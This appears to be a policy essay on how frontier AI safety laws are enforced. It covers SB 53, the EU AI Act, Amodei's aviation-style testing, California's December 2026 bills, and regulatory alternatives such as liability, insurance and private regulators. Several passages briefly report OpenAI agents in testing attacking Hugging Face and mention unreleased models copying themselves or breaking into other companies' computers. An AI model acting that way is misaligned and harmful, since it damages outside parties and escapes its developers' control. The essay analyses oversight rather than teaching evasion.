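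OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model. In September, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not done so for its latest models and may have violated SB 53, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Before SB 53 took effect in 2026, the Midas Project could only have embarrassed OpenAI. Now the attorney general can take such a complaint to court, though only he can sue for the penalty.

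The public cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are confidential and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its yearly summaries until 2027. The summaries will be anonymous, so they may disclose incidents without identifying which developers had them.

No court appears to have fined a developer under SB 53, and the European Commission does not appear to have fined one under its rules for general-purpose models. The lack of fines is weak evidence that developers are complying, because California's law is less than a year old, the Commission has been able to issue fines for only four months, and violations may go unnoticed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers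 and the attorney general's suspicions.

The laws may have changed companies' behavior despite the lack of fines. A company may keep a promise because breaking it has become illegal, and outsiders would not see the violation it avoided. The best evidence of this effect would be a company that changed its plans and cited the law as the reason.

There is no clear public example of SB 53 or the AI Act stopping or delaying a frontier model. In 2026, the US government used export controls and direct pressure to restrict several models. Those powers have affected releases far more than the laws written specifically for frontier AI, but they give officials wide discretion and developers little guidance on how to comply.

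SB 53 has had more influence on other lawmakers. New York and Illinois copied much of it, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law partly as a way to gather evidence. Regulating too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious danger. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose enough for the state to check their claims.

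So far California has done better at trusting AI developers than at checking what they do. The Carnegie report concludes that the state needs stronger outside evaluation and must make sure it hears about serious incidents. Its writers know the law well, but not all of them are outside observers. One now works at the office that receives the incident reports, and another at Anthropic.

### Keeping a promise and meeting a standard

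A law that makes a company follow its own policy can punish the more careful company. Suppose company A promises not to release a model unless its safeguards block 99 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons, while company B promises only to use "appropriate" safeguards. If A's safeguards turn out to block 98 per cent, A has broken the law. If B's block 60 per cent, B probably hasn't. If the law instead required every company to block 95 per cent, A would comply and B would not.

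A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed framework to comply with California's law, which suggests this incentive is real, though the company may have had other reasons.

Illinois's audits will not solve the problem, because the auditors will compare each company with its own standards, so an honest auditor would have to fail A and might pass B. The audits should still catch companies that write a strict policy and ignore it, something an outsider reading published documents can easily miss.

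Regulators have good reasons to start with companies' own policies. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A 95 per cent standard would be of little use if its test no longer resembled real attacks. When companies publish different frameworks, regulators can also compare them before choosing a rule for everyone.

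The EU has gone further than the states. Its AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks regardless of their own policies, and lets the Commission judge whether they have done enough. But the obligation is broad, and under the code of practice each company still decides how much risk is acceptable and must justify that choice.

### Amodei's case for testing like aviation's

Anthropic supported SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger rules. He explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. He thought the dangers had since become clear enough to regulate, especially after Claude Mythos Preview showed what a frontier model could do to computer security.

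Amodei proposed a system like the one the Federal Aviation Administration uses for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. It could use this power only for those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

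Under this plan, company B could no longer pass by promising little. The plan resembles the licensing that frontier developers have so far avoided. Because it would bind Anthropic's competitors too, it would address Anthropic's complaint that it could not take the strongest precautions alone.

The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Either could rely too heavily on what the developer tells them, as the FAA did with Boeing when it approved the 737 MAX, even though it had the power to refuse the plane.

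Power over releases would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the models. Unlike an uncertified aircraft, an unreleased model could copy itself or break into another company's computers. Amodei's plan also includes security standards and prompt incident reporting, which could help earlier in development. In September he went further and called for outside evaluators to work inside every frontier developer.

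### California's bills of December 2026

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that included some baseline safety standards and a way to shut models down. After the summer's incidents he asked a group of experts for new recommendations. One of them was Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation, with Askell and Brundage. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the group recommended that the state write baseline standards itself, that independent testers check models during training as well as before release, and that officials be able to order a shutdown in an emergency.

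On 7 December lawmakers introduced two bills based on this advice. One of them, Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill 1, would amend SB 53 in several ways. It would lower the law's threshold to 10²⁵ training operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A lower threshold matters because developers keep getting more from the same computing power, so a dangerous model may need fewer operations than earlier ones did.

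Developers would have to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. Evaluators assigned by the state would oversee large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release in an emergency.

The bill would also lower the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The Lost Coast Outpost reports that the bill would also require companies to disclose incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which the lower threshold alone would not have covered because nobody is known to have been hurt.

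State Senator Josh Becker's Senate Bill 27 addresses the speed of AI development. Developers would have to report each month how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and serving customers, and an independent party would check the figures. The state could cap the computing power used for frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay the use of new models to automate AI research. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted such a delay, but of only 14 days.

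A cap on research would probably achieve more than a minimum share for safety. In Gan's model, a common rule on the pace of research lowered the chance of catastrophe far more than a larger safety share did. However, a percentage cap does not limit the total amount of research. A company allowed to spend 30 per cent of its computing power on research could do twice as much by doubling the size of its data centres. Mowshowitz notes that one OpenAI employee who likes Assembly Bill 1 has doubts about percentage caps, and that Senate Bill 27 might also allow absolute limits.

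Mowshowitz supports both bills. A year earlier, he would not have endorsed one like Senate Bill 27, because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks that risk is worth taking because AI systems may soon improve themselves very quickly.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Outside check | Power over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No required audit | Cannot block a release |
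| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | No required audit | Cannot block a release |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts January 2027 | Annual audits from 2028 | Cannot block a release |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Commission can evaluate models | Can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal | Compulsory tests by outsiders | Could block or reverse a release |
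| Assembly Bill 1 | Introduced | Evaluators assigned by the state | Could suspend training, use or release |
| Senate Bill 27 | Introduced | Independent check of computing reports | Could limit research and internal use |

The legislature can begin work on the two bills in January. Newsom will leave office before they can pass, so he can prepare state agencies for them but cannot sign them. Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, sponsors both.

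### Whether Congress will override the states

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In December 2025 President Trump threatened in an executive order to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* concludes that Colorado, Utah and Texas dropped or narrowed some of their legislation as a result, but that the order did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

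Only Congress can replace the state laws with a national one. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would turn much of the three states' approach into federal law and, according to Newsweek, override state and local laws on the development of AI models for three years. They had not formally introduced it by early December.

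Companies reasonably complain about having to satisfy several states at once, and the states have already dealt with part of this problem. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three laws let developers meet some duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard. Under SB 53, for example, a developer could report incidents under a federal rule instead, if the state agreed that the rule was at least as strict.

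A federal override would go further, because it could also block requirements stricter than the federal ones. If Congress passed the draft as written, California might be unable to enforce much of Assembly Bill 1 or Senate Bill 27 until the three years were over. Developers replace their best models every few months, so that would be a long wait. If Congress instead adopted mandatory testing with the power to block a release, one law would bind developers in every state, including states that have never regulated AI.

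Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws. Trump could still veto a bill, and his administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord.

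## Could enforcement do more harm than good?

Markets neglect some of the harm AI can do, but governments may not do better. A regulator can misjudge the technology, shield large companies from competition or keep safety staff busy with paperwork. The case for enforcement depends on how likely these failures are and whether some forms of enforcement avoid them.

### What regulators know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner can gather all the knowledge an economy needs, because it is scattered among millions of people who know their own circumstances. Prices let these people coordinate without anyone collecting that knowledge. By the same reasoning, engineers who work with a model every day should find sensible precautions sooner than an official who reads about it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put it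 more bluntly when discussing AI in an interview quoted by Futurism, saying, "There's no one in the government who could get it right".

Governments are short of expertise. According to Tech Policy Press, most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. The US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a budget of $15 million, which the think tank Third Way considers too small for reliable testing.

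But prices reflect only costs that buyers or sellers bear, so the price of a chatbot subscription doesn't reflect harm to strangers. Hayek accepted this limit, and in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he gave factory smoke as an example of harm that calls for some substitute for the price system. Schmidt's position has shifted. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) reports that in 2024 he called for a market in companies that test AI.

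A related problem is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. The EU AI Act shows how quickly an early guess can become outdated. The European Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which are now the main focus of the Act's rules for frontier AI.

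Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. This favours reporting duties and rules with expiry dates over detailed technical requirements. It is also sometimes a reason to regulate early, because a developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights cannot take them back.

### Who gains from the rules

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that campaigns for regulation unite "Baptists", who sincerely fear a danger, with "bootleggers", who profit from the rules. The names come from American Prohibition, which religious campaigners wanted and illegal alcohol sellers profited from. Andreessen thought the bootleggers of AI were chief executives who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and openly released models. A year later he and Ben Horowitz, his co-founder at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called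 bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups.

Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights campaigner who shares few of their politics, has a similar worry about large technology companies. In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), he argued that if governments require these companies to police their users, only very large companies will be able to afford it. He would rather break the companies up and make it easier for rivals' products to work with theirs.

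Critics of enforcement can point to statements by the leaders of large AI companies. *The three challenges of AI regulation* (Wheeler, 2023) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman asking the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI and could revoke those licences. The subtitle of the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says Dario Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

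A company may gain from a good rule as well as a bad one, so its support proves little. The rule's thresholds are better evidence of which companies it favours. Most of the duties in California's SB 53, and in New York's similar law, fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. If those duties cost every covered company $5 million a year, that would be about 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns just over $500 million and 0.01 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. But a start-up that earns $100 million is exempt from most of the duties, so these laws give it a small advantage over both.

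The EU AI Act fits Andreessen's description better, because its threshold for systemic risk depends on a model's capabilities and the computing power used to train it, not on its developer's revenue, so a start-up could cross it. But training a model that large is expensive, and a company that can afford it can probably afford to document and test the result. Capture would be a greater danger under a licensing system, in which officials decide who may compete and established companies can lobby them over each decision. Andreessen and Horowitz also have a financial interest, since their firm invests in AI start-ups as well as in OpenAI.

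### Concentrated control

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, responds to a proposal for safety standards and possible licensing of frontier models. He argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always do harm in the wrong hands. He fears that a regulator that insists on a safe model will therefore push developers to keep the full model to themselves and offer the public only a restricted service.

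The few people with full access would then have far more power than everyone else. They could study and modify the model, use it to build better ones faster, and influence what the public reads. Others who want power would try to steal the model or get jobs at the companies and agencies that control it. Howard thinks a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world.

Howard would instead regulate how people use AI. People who do harm with AI would be liable for it, and anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection. Society could also protect dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA. He thinks this would be a much smaller job than policing the world's computers.

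Later events have weakened part of this argument. Howard wrote that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. If testing counts as use, a law about uses would have to cover developers' internal work, which is much of what Howard wanted to avoid.

Control of AI is also concentrated without licences. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Howard is right that a licence would make their position harder to challenge. But going without licences would not open up their best models, which they already keep closed for commercial reasons. Safety and openness conflict most for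 companies that want to publish their models' weights, because a strict licence might forbid it.

### Development abroad and open models

If one country makes AI development expensive, developers may move abroad or fall behind foreign rivals. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, argues that compliance with AI rules is much harder to verify than compliance with earlier controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. It expects self-interest to determine which countries comply. It recommends shaping AI development and making society more resilient instead of trying to prevent development.

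A company can't always escape regulation by moving abroad. The EU AI Act applies to models on the European market wherever the developer is based, so a company that left Paris for Singapore would still have to obey it or give up its European customers. A rule about research or training is easier to avoid, because it usually depends on where the work happens.

China is also a weaker excuse for inaction than it may appear. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires developers to test models on at least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Many of the forbidden answers are politically sensitive, and some observers think China's rules protect the public very little. But Chinese companies face binding technical requirements, and officials wrote them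 quickly. Nobody knows how much the requirements have affected the cost or quality of Chinese models.

Strict rules for Anthropic or OpenAI will not stop someone who wants help with a cyberattack from downloading an open model from a developer that no American or European regulator supervises. But if open models are six months behind the frontier, careful treatment of frontier models gives defenders six months to prepare. Anthropic gave defenders time in this way with Claude Mythos Preview, letting selected organisations use it to fix their security flaws first. Rules about a developer's own testing are useful whatever other companies publish, since a Chinese open model would not have made OpenAI's agents any less dangerous to Hugging Face.

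### What compliance costs

The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the side effects of the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, on more than 27,000 of the world's most popular websites. These websites use outside companies for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, their use of these companies fell by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

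Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been useless or intrusive, and the researchers did not estimate the value of the privacy people gained. But the fall in new apps is a serious loss, because people would probably have liked some of the apps that were never released.

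These results support Doctorow's worry about privacy law more than Andreessen's about frontier safety law. The GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, even very small ones, whereas SB 53 covers a few very large companies. Rules for everyone who builds or uses AI would be more likely than SB 53 to repeat the GDPR's effects.

Neither study shows whether compliance displaces real safety work, and the laws on frontier AI are too new for similar research. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, illustrates the risk. Hadfield and Clark explain that it requires a company to write a responsible AI policy, assess its systems' impact, check that staff are competent and keep records. The company sets its own objectives and works out the technical details. It could do all this conscientiously without learning whether its model can help someone make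 a weapon. The company would learn more, with less paperwork, from a rule that required it to pass a test of that ability, provided that someone could design a good test.

### Shavell's test

Regulation is only one way to make a company careful. The threat of a lawsuit is another, and in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) the economist Steven Shavell asked when each works better. His answer depends on four things:

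- **Knowledge.** If a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, liability is better, because the company can choose the right precautions itself. If the regulator knows more, rules are better.
- **Ability to pay.** A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little to fear from a lawsuit.
- **Escape from suit.** Liability also fails if victims don't know who hurt them, have lost too little to sue, or cannot prove their case.
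- **Running costs.** Courts cost money only when someone sues, but a regulator must inspect careful and careless companies alike.

The first and last considerations often favour liability, and the other two favour regulation, so the answer can differ from one AI harm to another.

| | An agent deletes a customer's files | A developer leaks personal data | A model causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
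| **Who knows the risk?** | Developer | Developer | Each side knows part of it |
| **Can the developer pay?** | Yes | Usually | No |
| **Can it escape suit?** | Rarely | Often | Possibly |
| **Which costs less to run?** | Courts | One regulator, if losses are small and widespread | Either is cheap compared with the harm |
| **Better tool** | Liability | Both | Regulation |

A court or a refund is enough for the deleted files, because the customer knows what happened and the developer would find the fault faster than an inspector. The law may still need to stop developers from using the small print to avoid responsibility.

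If each victim of the leak loses $20 and only one in 20 sues, the developer would pay for 5 per cent of the harm. A court could correct this by awarding $400 to each person who sued, and a class action could combine many small claims. But many victims will never learn that their data leaked, or where it leaked from, so a regulator that can investigate without waiting for a complaint is also useful. Liability is still worth keeping because it rewards a developer for precautions the regulator hasn't thought of.

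Liability is least useful when a catastrophe would cost more than the developer's assets. The developer knows more about the model, but the government knows more about some of the threats, especially where the details of weapons are secret. Running inspections also costs little because there are only a few frontier developers. Shavell's test therefore favours preventive checks for this kind of harm, though not for every AI product. The test doesn't show that a particular regulator will be competent, so Hayek's objection still matters to how the checks are designed.

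### Insurance

An insurer can charge a developer every year for the risk of a lawsuit that may be years away. Suppose a developer's agents have a 1 in 50 chance each year of doing $500 million of damage to other companies, for which the developer would be liable. The insurer can expect to pay out an average of $10 million a year. A $4 million safeguard that halved the risk would save the insurer $5 million, so the insurer could cut the premium by more than the safeguard costs. The insurer can also refuse cover, as boiler insurers did.

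This works much less well for the largest risks. The model in the earlier example has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a safeguard costing $300 million a year would remove that risk. An insurer that covers the first $10 billion has an expected payout of only $10 million a year, so it can't offer a discount anywhere near $300 million. If it insists on the safeguard, the developer can look for a less demanding insurer. An insurer covering the full $1 trillion would have enough reason to insist, but no insurer could pay such a claim.

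American nuclear law deals with a similar problem by making the industry share the cost. Each reactor's operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators must contribute. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at roughly that amount. A similar pool would make AI developers pay for one another's disasters, which would give them a reason to watch one another. But a pool of that size would cover only a small part of a $1 trillion loss.

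A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers have no trusted outside source for judging catastrophic AI risk, and that compulsory independent testing would help them create a market. If so, insurance could replace other regulation only after such testing was required.

### Industry bodies with power to punish

The Cato Institute suggests that regulating AI in a similar way to brokers in the United States could let technical organisations update tests quickly while the government kept the final say. Brokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private body that inspects its members and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and reviews its rules.

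In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a U.S.-led global AI watchdog. According to Fortune (2026), the leading AI companies would fund it, and its board would include independent experts and people who work on open models. It would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangers. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports praise from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The White House Accord that followed in September relies instead on auditors that each company hires.

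*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* points out that an industry-funded body could pay testers what AI companies pay them. Such a body might also be harder for a president to misuse. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. But a private body can also abuse its power. In 2024 a US appeals court stopped the private regulator FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body may use without supervision.

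Companies could control a regulatory body they pay for. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* replies that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least give outsiders a role. This reply holds only if outsiders can win disagreements with the companies. AI companies already have something close to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Lawfare notes that it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight.

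Wheeler has argued against letting companies regulate themselves since before the Accord. Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), which he wrote in March with Bill Baer, a former head of the US government's antitrust division, says the main problem is that a handful of people make decisions about AI and answer mostly to themselves and their shareholders. It argues that large technology companies harmed privacy and spread misinformation because they kept the profits while society bore the consequences. "Power does not regulate itself", Wheeler and Baer conclude, and they call for an expert federal agency with enforceable rules. In October, Wheeler's *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) objected that the Accord lets companies decide how much oversight they will have.

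This argument leaves room for some industry bodies. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), which Wheeler co-wrote, finds two faults in voluntary codes: the least careful company can undo everyone else's work, and nobody can punish it. It recommends FINRA and the body that writes reliability rules for North America's electricity grid as models, because a public agency oversees each of them. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article on the lessons of financial crises, similarly accepts a narrow role for such bodies, but not as a replacement for public oversight. Hassabis's plan would meet Wheeler's two objections once membership and testing became compulsory, but not during the voluntary period.

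### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, who helped advise California, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want governments to set the goals of regulation and private companies to work out the methods. Under their plan, a government licenses several private regulators, and every AI developer must hire one. Developers can choose the cheapest or most efficient regulator and switch if they are unhappy. To keep its licence, each regulator must show that the developers it supervises meet the government's goals.

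To reduce the risk of biological weapons, the government would set a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license only companies whose tests gave high confidence that a model could not help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts would keep checking these companies and tighten the requirements as they learned more. Politicians would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the testing companies would compete to find better ways to measure it.

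The plan addresses Hayek's objection better than a conventional agency does, but a regulator that needs customers may be tempted to go easy on them. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis were protected from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government could pay private regulators to resist that temptation. Each regulator chooses to be thorough or lax. Being thorough costs it 1 unit and lets it catch an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while being lax costs nothing and catches nobody. AI companies see this choice before deciding whether to be safe. The government offers a payment of 1.2 units in one of two ways. A bounty rewards a regulator for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government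 takes it back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour.

| How AI companies behave | Bounty: thorough | Bounty: lax | Vigilant: thorough | Vigilant: lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

With a bounty for catching unsafe companies, a lax regulator always does better than a thorough one. A bigger bounty would not help, because companies would behave safely while the regulator was thorough, leaving it nobody to catch. The vigilant payment makes thoroughness worthwhile in the most important case, when companies behave safely only if someone is checking. But a regulator whose companies are always safe earns more by becoming lax, and some companies may then become unsafe again.

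Bova and colleagues also compared this market with a government that regulates companies directly and is equally good at catching them. Direct regulation prevented more unsafe behaviour, but it also slowed companies down when the model counted the risk as worth taking. Private regulators stopped being thorough in those cases because it was no longer profitable. The market's apparent advantage comes from a basic model that counts only the companies' own payoffs and leaves out harm to the public. When the researchers added large enough harm to outsiders, excessive regulation was no longer an important concern. For catastrophes, then, the model gives much less reason to prefer private regulators to a competent public one.

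The vigilant payment also works only if the government can discover what a private regulator missed, so the government would need its own expert testers. Hadfield and Clark hope that it could manage with fewer, because it might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. But only a handful of developers work at the frontier. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies could hardly support a competitive market of regulators, and losing a customer would hurt each regulator badly.
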